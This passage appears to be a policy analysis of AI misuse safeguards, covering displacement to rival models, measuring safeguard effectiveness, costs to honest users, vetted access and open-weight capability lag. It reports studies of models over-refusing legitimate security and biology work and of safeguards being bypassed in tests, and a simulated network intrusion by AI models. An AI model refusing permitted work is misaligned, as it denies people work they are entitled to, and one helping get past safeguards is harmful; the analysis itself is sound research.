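Suppose a rival company offers a model with weaker safeguards. With that model, the project takes 25 weeks, and 35% of novices would persist that long, so there would be 3.5 successes a year even if the first developer released nothing. If the first developer released its model without safeguards, there would be 4. If it released the model with safeguards, novices would use the rival's model and there would still be 3.5. The safeguards would therefore prevent only 0.5 successes a year, whereas they would prevent 3.5 if there were no rival.

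If the experts include the rival in the no-release case, the safeguarded model adds no risk, and the developer's safety case looks better because a competitor is careless. That result fairly measures whether the developer's model makes matters worse, but it is easy to mistake for evidence that the safeguards reduced misuse. If the experts leave the rival out, they overstate what the safeguards prevent. An evaluator could avoid both mistakes by publishing two estimates, one that includes other models and one that doesn't. FAR.AI's comparison could help here because it assumes that a refused attacker will try several models.

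The safety case also requires the developer to improve the safeguards or restrict access within a month if a new method defeats them after release. In one simulation, the risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit, because novices needed time to finish their projects. But a month's delay would be far too long for a surge of abuse like the one on Grok.

### Prices and the lifetime of workarounds

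Researchers could check the testers' results against prices in illicit markets, which reflect what real offenders pay. They could record the prices of resold accounts, nudification services and methods for evading safeguards, as the Cambridge index does for fake accounts. Clymer and colleagues go further and have the developer buy evasion methods whenever they become cheap enough for a novice.

But a higher price can mean either that safeguards have reduced supply or that more people want to buy. To tell which, researchers also need to know how much sellers sell.

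| Price | Sales | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Down | Access has become harder to get |
| Up | Up | More offenders want it |
| Down | Up | Access has become easier to get |
| Down | Down | Offenders have lost interest, perhaps because another tool is better |

In the last case, a safeguard could be working perfectly while abuse moves elsewhere. A free open-weight model also limits the price of resold accounts, because nobody who knows about it will pay much more for an account than the better quality is worth to them. A stable price is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard has failed. Asking prices can also mislead, particularly where many sellers are frauds.

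Researchers can also use the lifetime of a workaround to estimate how much time offenders who need access every day must spend searching for new ones. If a workaround takes 10 hours to find and works for five days, the offender spends an average of two hours a day searching. If it works for 50 days, the average falls to 12 minutes. Researchers can measure lifetimes by testing each workaround daily from the day it appears on a forum, as long as they include those that still work at the end of the study. This will probably underestimate how long workarounds last for offenders in general, because providers can also read public forums and are likely to close the workarounds they find there first.

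### Following offenders and staggering safeguards

Tracking groups after a ban would provide more direct evidence of displacement. Providers could give a trusted third party encrypted identifiers for every group they ban, not only those that make interesting case studies, and the third party could check for matches at other providers 30 and 90 days later. A group with no match may have given up or may be running a private model, so the third party would also need social media companies to report whether the group was still posting. Those companies can count a group's posts regardless of which model wrote them.

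Even a complete follow-up can't show what the groups would have done without the ban. To estimate that, a provider could introduce a safeguard to users in stages, in random order. Everyone would eventually receive it, and users who hadn't received it yet would serve as a comparison.

According to *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* (2026), Anthropic tested identity checks on a limited sample from April and extended them to personal accounts on 8 July. The checks apply when the company suspects abuse or an underage user. They do not cover corporate customers or people who use the model through its API. If Anthropic chose the April sample at random from suspicious accounts, comparing it with the other suspicious accounts could show whether the checks reduced abuse. Business accounts would make a worse comparison because they differ from personal ones and because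 offenders might open them to avoid the checks.

Assigning individual accounts at random can also exaggerate a safeguard's effect, because offenders blocked in one group can move to accounts in the other. Suppose two equal groups would each produce 100 abusive incidents. Checks in one group stop 40, but the offenders repeat 30 of them from accounts in the other. The groups end up with 60 and 130 incidents, so the safeguard appears to have prevented 70 when the total has fallen by only 10. Assigning whole countries instead would keep more of the displacement within each group, but there would be fewer countries than accounts to compare, and offenders can disguise their location.

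### What data each side would need

A provider already has most of the data it needs to measure refusals, bans and repeated attempts. It can also make estimates that nobody else can. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), for example, reports that customers who broke Anthropic's rules accounted for 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. To learn what happens outside its service, a provider needs platforms to report what happened to the accounts it flagged, other providers to report which banned groups reappeared, and victims or banks to report losses.

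Outside researchers, by contrast, can monitor forums, prices and published content, but they don't know exactly when a provider changed a safeguard or whom the change affected. A useful release would include the date of each change and weekly counts of detected abuse by type, using consistent definitions. It would also include the total number of accounts and requests, so that researchers could separate growth in abuse from growth in use, and the results of a fixed test or random audit, so that they could estimate what share of the abuse the provider was detecting. Providers could publish all of this without revealing the technical details of their safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes a similar approach to privacy, in which the institute looks for patterns of misuse in anonymised usage data.

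Independent incident records can help measure how much misuse occurs. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, with records up to the end of August, and concludes that incidents of misuse and crime are rising rapidly. Such a count doesn't depend on what providers choose to disclose. But it can rise because journalists report more incidents, and a report of a fraud rarely identifies the model involved. The count could show that misuse is growing despite safeguards, but not how much misuse there would be without them.

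In November 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it is uncertain how well safeguards work, partly because there are few shared measures of their real-world performance over time. Agreeing on what counts as an incident would be a good start, because nobody can add up abuse across providers that define it differently.

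## What friction costs legitimate users

A safeguard can reduce misuse and still do more harm than good, because nearly every measure that hinders offenders also hinders honest users. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. The harm can extend beyond those users. If academics lose access to leading models, for example, society becomes worse at finding their flaws. But honest users also gain when misuse falls. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies had not invested in blocking it.

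### Weighing misuse against use

Suppose people use a model *U* times for legitimate purposes, each worth *v* on average, and *M* times for abuse, each doing harm *h*. A safeguard flags a share *t* of the misuses and a share *f* of the legitimate uses. It removes a fraction *a* of the harm from each misuse it flags, and a fraction *b* of the value of each legitimate use it flags. The harm prevented, divided by the value lost, is

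(*M* × *h*)/(*U* × *v*) × (*t* × *a*)/(*f* × *b*)

Anderljung and Hazell call the left-hand factor the Value Ratio. It is high when misuse is common or severe. The right-hand factor is the Targetedness Ratio, which is high when the safeguard rarely mistakes use for misuse and affects misuse more. If the product is above one, the safeguard prevents more harm than it costs legitimate users. (In prose, Anderljung and Hazell define targetedness the other way up, but only the version in their equation makes a higher number favour the safeguard.)

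Displacement lowers *a* without reducing what honest users lose. If a safeguard stops every misuse it flags, but offenders then do 90% of the harm with another tool, *a* is only 0.1.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly proposes judging individual requests about hacking by weighing the potential harm of an answer against its benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users are likely to ask.

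### One million accounts

Suppose a provider has one million accounts, of which 100 are malicious, and its monitoring flags 90% of the malicious accounts and 0.1% of the honest ones. It then flags 90 malicious accounts and about 1,000 honest ones, so only about 8% of the flagged accounts are malicious. The share is this low because honest accounts outnumber malicious ones by about 10,000 to one. If 10,000 of the accounts were malicious, the same monitoring would flag 9,000 malicious accounts and 990 honest ones, and about 90% of its flags would be correct.

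An imprecise detector would be useless when offenders are rare, because most of the users it flagged would be honest. Anderljung and Hazell mention an OpenAI classifier that caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. If a provider had 100 offenders and one million honest users, a misuse detector with those rates would catch 26 offenders and wrongly flag 90,000 honest users.

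The best response to the 1,090 accounts depends on how much each option costs an honest user. The table below uses invented numbers. A brief phone check costs an honest user $5 in time and trouble, and a ban costs $200 in lost work. The check makes a third of the offenders give up. A ban makes two-thirds give up, and the rest open new accounts. In the last row, staff review each flagged account before any ban, clearing 95% of the honest users and confirming 90% of the offenders.

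| Response | Honest users affected | Total cost to them | Offenders who give up | Cost per offender stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief check | 1,000 | $5,000 | 30 | $167 |
| Immediate ban | 1,000 | $200,000 | 60 | $3,333 |
| Ban after human review | 50 | $10,000 | 54 | $185 |

The brief check is easy to justify even though 92% of the flags are wrong. An immediate ban stops 30 more offenders for an extra $195,000, or $6,500 each, so it makes sense only if each would have done more harm than that. Human review keeps most of the ban's benefit at a twentieth of the cost to honest users. However, it takes staff about 180 hours at ten minutes per account, and they read the activity of 1,000 people who did nothing wrong.

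### Who gets refused

Security professionals have to ask about attacks to stop them. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All of the requests were legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. The models refused 44% of requests about making a system more secure and none about analysing logs.

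The models refused 22% of requests from students who mentioned that they were on the defending team or that the competition was authorised, compared with 12% of other requests. When the researchers removed these statements, the rate on the same tasks fell to 14%. The higher refusal rate is understandable, since offenders make the same claims and a model can't check them. The 12.2% figure also overstates outright refusals, because it includes vague answers.

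Newer models have similar problems. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) reports that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it warned that the model's cautious safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, but said they would trigger in under 5% of sessions. That figure counts every session in which a safeguard triggered, rightly or wrongly, so it is not a false-positive rate, as a practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief called it. The practitioner also reported seeing far more false alarms in testing. If safeguards triggered in 5% of 10,000 sessions, and only one session were malicious, at least 499 of the 500 triggers would affect honest users.

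Many of these errors are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks even though they are probably harmless, to reduce the chance that a harmful one gets through. After Amazon researchers found a weakness in the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

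Biologists have had even more trouble. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and agent software on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Most refusals came from providers' filters, which act before the model processes the request.

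On these tasks, *t*/*f* is below one for most of the systems, so their refusals are worse targeted than random refusals would be. This is partly because the researchers wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid alarming words, while the routine ones were full of terms such as "pathogen". Careless offenders would presumably use the alarming words too, so the test is weak evidence of how filters perform against them. It does show that filters block virologists for using the ordinary vocabulary of their field.

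Developers can target safeguards more precisely. *BioTIER* (2026) criticises the usual choice between refusing broad categories of biology and being permissive about all of it. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a purpose-built filter wrongly blocked 1.0% of 300 harmless prompts about proteins, while Llama Guard 3, an existing filter, blocked 11.3%. The new filter still caught 92% of harmful requests that testers had disguised as legitimate research.

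Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked Fable 5 from answering almost all biology questions at launch to avoid delaying the model by weeks or months. The system passed these questions to a weaker model, which disrupts users less than a refusal. In August, Anthropic narrowed the filter and reported that such transfers fell by about 85% in its tests, so it now considered most of the previously blocked questions acceptable. Patients, students and doctors benefited, but professional virologists and drug designers still got the weaker model.

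Identity checks burden legitimate users who don't have a current physical ID. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires an original government photo ID, and sometimes a selfie. The company does not accept expired documents, digital driving licences or temporary paper IDs. Someone waiting for a replacement passport may fail the check, while an offender with a resold account never has to show a document. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* reported that the checks apply in only a "small number of cases". Anthropic allows several attempts and offers help to people who fail, but does not say how many legitimate users it turns away.

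### Vetted access

Unlike a model, a provider can check whether a student really is on the defending team. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI was shifting its emphasis from restricting what its models do to verifying who uses them. Approved defenders get fewer refusals from OpenAI's classifiers.

Verifying legitimate users can make monitoring much more precise. Suppose security professionals account for 800 of the 1,000 wrongful flags in the example. If the provider verifies them all and stops flagging their ordinary work, 290 flags remain, and the share that are correct rises from 8% to 31%.

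Vetting works if it burdens honest users less than offenders. For a professional who uses the model every day, one application can cover months of work, whereas an offender has to reveal a real identity or fake one, and may lose access soon afterwards. Some offenders will still get through, and OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application page for its cybersecurity programme, says the checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

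Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* asks for more evidence as the permitted work becomes more dangerous.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks to test security | Organisations only | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
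| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations only | Up to 25 | None |

A freelance penetration tester can't get beyond the lowest tier, however honest or skilled. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and proof of recent work. Providers can apply these rules more easily than they can judge character, but the rules favour established institutions. Even approved users encounter some wrongful refusals.

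Biologists have had to wait longer. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers", but the programme is open only to select institutions. In August, Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions while still limiting biologists and chemists to weaker models. Life scientists can now apply for advanced capabilities through a separate programme, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

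The lack of identity checks can also hurt honest users. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. The company couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 did not return to general use until 1 July.

### What users give up in return

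Users who go through vetting give up some privacy. A contractor called Persona holds their ID and selfie, which Anthropic can view when needed, such as to review an appeal. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on this data. But members of its cybersecurity programme must generally also let it keep records of their use. A security team's records may describe weaknesses in its own systems that it hasn't yet fixed. Ordinary users face scrutiny too. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the automated checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations.

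Providers also gain power over who can do certain kinds of work. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Under OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the company can suspend an organisation without a refund, and most customers must cover any third party's losses from a breach of the terms. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic was extending access to a model for finding security flaws to about 200 organisations, but that it declined to name the new ones. A company outside the group can't easily tell whether its competitors have better defences.

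Hidden safeguards increase this power. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had covertly limited Fable 5's usefulness for AI research, then reversed the policy after a backlash. In an apology quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said that users can't probe an invisible safeguard, so it can be narrower and cause very few false positives. Anderljung and Hazell make a similar case for secrecy, comparing it to not telling drivers where the speed cameras are. But people who don't know about a restriction can't appeal against it or switch to another model. Some of those affected may have worked for Anthropic's competitors, which would give the company a commercial motive that outsiders should be able to examine.

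### Do honest users pay most of the cost?

Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals hinder defenders but barely affect attackers. An attacker can switch to a model without safeguards, but a defender at a bank usually has to use what the employer has approved, and can't spend an hour rewording questions during an attack. An automated defence system may be unable to reword them at all. Where the fallback is nearly as cheap, as with bulk text, an offender loses very little, while a defender without an approved alternative may lose all of the model's help. If every offender were determined and well informed, safeguards like these would mostly burden honest people. However, Campbell and colleagues measured only how refusals affect defenders, and assumed that attackers get around them.

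The opposing argument is that most abuse comes from people who will not spend money or effort to avoid safeguards. Anderljung and Hazell think it is worth reducing the number of people capable of serious harm, even if some could train their own models. Grok supports the argument for sexual images, since a paywall and a filter apparently removed most of them from X. But a few committed offenders may still cause most of the harm, as with the organised comment teams.

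A safeguard is therefore worth its cost only if the people who give up would have caused enough of the harm. Suppose the 90 offenders in the monitoring example would have caused $900,000 of harm. An immediate ban costs honest users $200,000, so it is worthwhile only if the offenders who give up would have caused at least 22% of that harm. Human review lowers the threshold to about 1%, not counting staff time. A carefully targeted safeguard can thus be worthwhile even when determined offenders cause nearly all the harm.

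A provider can also make costs grow with the number of attempts. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, including those its biology classifier stops, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. These charges add up for a team that tries thousands of times, but an honest user who triggers the filter once barely notices. Anthropic limits the charges to the categories where it makes the fewest mistakes.

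If banned groups soon reappeared elsewhere, as active as before, while professionals abandoned legitimate work or failed vetting, that would suggest safeguards mostly burden honest users. If total harm fell as a provider introduced a safeguard in stages, and few of the people it stopped turned up on other services, that would support the view that most abuse comes from people who give up when blocked. Anthropic's update to its biology filter offers a partial test, because it reached the company's own apps on 6 August and some cloud platforms only later. Comparing legitimate biology work on the apps and those platforms during the gap could show how much the old filter had suppressed, though their customers differ. The comparison could not show whether misuse rose, because biological attacks are too rare to measure a change. Fraud is common enough that a provider could measure the effects on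 both legitimate work and misuse by relaxing a fraud filter for randomly chosen groups of users.

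## Where raising the cost is not enough

Friction is much better suited to fraud than to catastrophic attacks, because one successful biological attack might do more harm than all the fraud a provider ever stops. For the same reason, relaxing a safeguard as an experiment may be acceptable for fraud but not for biological weapons. Friction also becomes less effective over time, as the same capability becomes cheaper and easier to get elsewhere.

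### Many small harms or one large one

Spam, fake comments and mass harassment do harm through volume, so a safeguard that stops half the messages prevents roughly half the harm. But one successful biological attack or major intrusion can do more harm than thousands of smaller incidents, so which offenders give up matters much more than how many do.

Suppose 1,000 casual offenders would cause 1 unit of harm each, and two capable offenders would cause 1,000 each. Friction stops 90% of the harm from the casual offenders and 10% of the harm from the capable ones.

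| Offenders | Number | Total harm without friction | Share prevented | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 1,000 | 1,000 | 90% | 900 |
| Capable | 2 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| All | 1,002 | 3,000 | 37% | 1,100 |

Casual incidents fall by 90%, but total harm falls by only 37%. The 37% is an average over possible outcomes, because each of the two capable offenders either gives up or carries on. If each independently has a 10% chance of giving up, there is an 81% chance that both carry on, in which case total harm falls by 30%. Stopping the last 100 casual offenders would prevent another 100 units of harm. Raising each capable offender's chance of giving up from 10% to 15% would prevent the same amount on average, though the provider's incident count would hardly change.

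Companies already treat biology as a special case. Bengio and colleagues report that several added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

Friction mostly delays a catastrophe that needs only one successful attempt. Suppose there are 20 attempts a year, each with a 5% chance of succeeding. The first success comes after a year on average. If friction halves the number of attempts, it comes after two years. The chance of a success in the first year drops from 64% to 40%, a real gain, but over five years the chance is above 90% either way. If attempts are rare, halving them roughly halves the risk even over several years. The value of friction therefore depends on how many people are trying, which is hard to know, and on what everyone else does with the extra time.

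### Why friction wears off

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, separates two costs that people often confuse: the cost of training the best model in the world, which rises every year, and the cost of matching any fixed level of performance, which falls quickly once somebody has reached it. She writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later. The second cost is the one that matters for an offender who wants to break into a power company, because that takes a fixed level of skill.

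The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the cost of hacking tasks with closed and open-weight models. On tasks that both models solved every time, the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released four months later, cost $6.12. In a similar comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures don't show that hard attacks have become 98% cheaper, because they are based on advertised prices and tasks that both models always solve are presumably among the easier ones. On AISI's simulated networks, a long run cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Opus 4.5, but DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far.

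Harder attacks are affordable too. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the newer GLM-5.3 attacked the Firefox browser using about $1,000 of computing power. It worked from security fixes that Firefox's developer had published but not yet delivered to users. That cost would deter a curious teenager but is unlikely to deter a criminal group.

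These prices matter because open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by only an estimated four to eight months, depending on the test. The table combines AISI's results with three others. Two come from the research group Epoch AI, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and Edwards and Emberson's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026). The third comes from the US government, in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026).

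| Source | What it tested | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, combined index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | General ability | Best since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
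| NIST | General ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |

The trend is unclear. AISI's tests of models from 2025 showed a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking, so the gap has narrowed by that measure. But Edwards and Emberson found that the gap in general ability had widened slightly, from three months to four. The sources may also measure the lag differently. AISI measures the time between two models' release dates. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say Barry's 6–7 months is counted back from October, when GLM-5.3 had already been out for two months. If that is how the index works, the lag between releases would be closer to four or five months.

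A model can be only slightly behind the leaders in time and still be much less capable if the leaders have just made a jump, as they did in April 2026. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, scored 32.2% in a joint British and American assessment, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. GLM-5.3 came out a month later. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, a competitor, report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it is good at building complete attacks without help, like the first of the April models. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never got past Claude's.

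Friction also weakens on hosted models as workarounds spread, but the provider can strengthen its safeguards in response. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an offender would need about 12 tries on average to succeed, instead of between two and three. Friction on a leading hosted model can therefore increase even while the effort an attack takes overall falls, because offenders can switch to the best unmonitored model.

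### A $168 break-in

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, suggests that a serious intrusion can cost very little. It describes tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A model had first completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only that April.

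The models' goal was to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. They worked out their own methods, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, or about $11 an hour, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*), which makes it likely that its true success rate on this network is above 78%. The five hours in Constantin's title may refer to the fastest run.

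The attack would cost a real offender $168 with an unprotected model. AISI had switched off the safeguards, so the test didn't measure how much they would add to the cost. They might add a lot, because a 15-hour attack run on a hosted model gives the provider 15 hours to notice it.

Several other conditions made the attack easier for the models. The network's machines had automated protection, but no security team was watching the network, and no human or AI responded to the intrusion. AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems more directly than the designers intended. The network was also small and had no real users or cloud services, unlike most companies' networks.

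The lack of defenders in AISI's test may matter most. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on separate tasks and found that it was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting weaknesses. The two models scored about the same on evasion, which presumably means avoiding detection, at 52% and 51%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that offenders could use the model to do meaningful damage to real systems, but that it did not succeed against fully hardened targets. A live security team might therefore have caught some of the intrusions in AISI's test.

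Other limits of the test may lead it to understate the risk. AISI thinks the models could perform better with improved supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering them, and it did not measure how much they would help a human attacker.

So the result shows that cost won't stop criminals who get hold of such a model without its safeguards, though it doesn't show that they can break into a well-run company for $168. Lack of skill may not stop them either. Novices on hacking forums got little out of weaker models, largely because they didn't know what to ask, but these models needed only a goal. Somebody still has to set up the model and connect it to the target's network, but that takes much less expertise than the attack itself.

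If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one of them will match this result by about the middle of 2027. That is a rough projection, and AISI warns that the lag it measured doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the latest jumps. Developers might also hold back dangerous capabilities. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot deliberately reduced its newest model's ability to write working attacks before releasing the weights. This aims to remove the skill itself, rather than train the model to refuse. It isn't yet clear whether others can restore the skill with further training, and other developers don't have to follow Moonshot's example.

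### Nonproliferation, resilience or more layers

Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) argue for strict nonproliferation, which means keeping models capable of catastrophic misuse away from malicious people indefinitely. Toner explains the reasoning behind this position. Advanced AI could make it much easier to disable critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen, and enough people want to do such things that some will try. Existing defences can't reliably stop them, and a single success could kill thousands or millions of people. On this view, a safeguard that deters nine offenders in ten is not enough, because the tenth could still cause a catastrophe.

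Their programme, as Toner describes it, has three parts. Governments would track advanced chips to restrict their spread. Developers would secure the weights of dangerous models. Technical safeguards, including refusals and monitoring, would make those models less useful for attacks, but they would be of little use if the weights were not secure.

Toner accepts all the premises of the argument for nonproliferation but rejects its conclusion. Controls can work on the most advanced models because training one takes an enormous computing cluster, which is hard to hide. But terrorists need only a fixed level of capability, and the computing power needed to reach it keeps falling. Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium, until anyone with a large enough plot of land comes under suspicion because soil naturally contains traces of it. Inspectors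 would have to watch more and more people and would still miss more of the danger. Toner therefore thinks a serious attempt at permanent nonproliferation would be ineffective and a threat to freedom.

Toner proposes instead treating the gap between the leading models and the widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a period when society knows what offenders will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Preparing for hacking could mean helping the companies that run critical infrastructure to rework their security, building the best models' abilities into defensive software, and planning how to recover from a major attack. For biology, it could mean screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. Toner offers these as a sketch and claims no expertise in either field.

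As part of this plan, Toner favours limited measures that delay the spread of a capability, and sees value in keeping new leading models private for a while. Better forecasting also lengthens the buffer, because defenders can start earlier. Toner suspects that many who call for nonproliferation really want a delay of a year or two, which is close to Toner's own position. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, however, say explicitly that they want more.

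The third position is that layered partial barriers are enough for most threats. It appears more in companies' practices than in published arguments. OpenAI combines stronger refusals with stricter limits for accounts it considers risky and wider monitoring of those users, but does not claim that this will stop everyone. AISI says that no current approach guarantees the safety of open-weight models, but that several together could meaningfully reduce the risk.

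Layers of safeguards are most effective when they sit at different steps of an attack and belong to different organisations. Barriers on the same hosted model are not independent, because an offender who switches to an open-weight model avoids all of them at once. If an offender has to get past three independent barriers and each stops 70% of attempts, fewer than 3% get through. But if two of the three are on the hosted model and the third is elsewhere, such as a check by a company that sells synthetic DNA, 30% of attempts by offenders who switch will get through, about 11 times the share that would get past three independent barriers.

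### How long the delay lasts and who uses it

Toner and the advocates of nonproliferation agree about how bad the worst attacks could be but disagree about whether anyone can keep a capability scarce for long. Later evidence supports Toner's doubts, at least for hacking. The open-weight models that have closed the gap, GLM, DeepSeek and Kimi, all come from Chinese companies, so an American rule on locking down weights would not have stopped their release. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could answer that nobody has tried their full programme, in which controls on chips would make such models harder to train. Toner agrees that export controls can limit who trains the most advanced models. That might lengthen the lag, but it wouldn't keep any capability out of reach permanently.

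However, a lag of four to seven months is also a problem for Toner's argument, because it may be too short for defenders to use. Suppose defenders need 12 months to prepare for a new capability, and offenders who have it do 100 units of harm a month until the defenders finish.

| Lag before offenders get the capability | Harm if defenders start at once | Harm if defenders wait for the first attacks |
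|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 800 | 1,200 |
| 7 months | 500 | 1,200 |
| 12 months | 0 | 1,200 |

Three months of extra delay prevent 300 units of harm if defenders have already begun work, but otherwise only postpone that harm.

Defenders have a mixed record of using the time they are given. Anthropic at first released Claude Mythos Preview, which in April was its most capable hacking model, only to trusted defenders. According to Fasano and colleagues, those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before the comparable GLM-5.3 arrived. That is an impressive use of about four months, but a vulnerability remains dangerous until users have installed a fix. The Firefox experiment shows that publishing a fix can help attackers before users install it. Finding flaws faster may therefore create more of these openings unless software companies also deliver updates faster.

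Governments have been slower. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that intelligence allies expected AI to accelerate cyber threats dramatically within months, but that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure the risk were delaying preparations. After the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

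Some of this slowness comes from the need to coordinate. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) argue in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that exploiting an existing weakness takes less coordination than defending everything. An attacker needs one unpatched system, whereas the defenders of a country's hospitals must persuade thousands of managers to spend money on a threat that hasn't yet reached them. Toner concedes that preparation may fail for such reasons, or because a new technique suddenly makes models that are already public much better at hacking. If AI advances fast enough to bring several new threats at once, Toner is pessimistic about society's chances.

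### How bad the worst misuse is

The case for layered barriers depends mainly on how severe the harm would be. A safeguard against spam or fake comments may be worthwhile even if it stops most offenders for only a few months and then needs replacing. Tracking every advanced chip in the world would be an excessive response to political spam. It looks far more reasonable as a way to prevent engineered pathogens, provided it works, because even a month in which a few people can make one is too long.

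Major intrusions lie somewhere in between, and their severity depends partly on the victim. A company with tested backups might lose a few days' work to an attack that would put a competitor without them out of business. Better recovery can therefore limit the damage even when the attack is no harder to carry out and nobody knows which model the attacker used.

There are fewer ways to recover from a biological attack, but attackers need materials as well as instructions, and a downloaded model doesn't supply materials. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can therefore make misuse harder by screening orders, even when the model's weights are open. This protection is partial, because a buyer may find a supplier that doesn't screen. There is also little good evidence on how far open models lag behind closed ones in biology. AISI cautions that its measurements of hacking don't carry over to other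 fields. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI that puts GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on both hacking and biology tasks. The model refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks in that evaluation. A separate US government assessment from NIST found that GLM-5.2 did block some sensitive biology questions, though fewer than American models did. Neither result shows that a novice could carry out the laboratory work, and someone who thinks most novices would fail at that stage has much less reason to want strict controls on the models.
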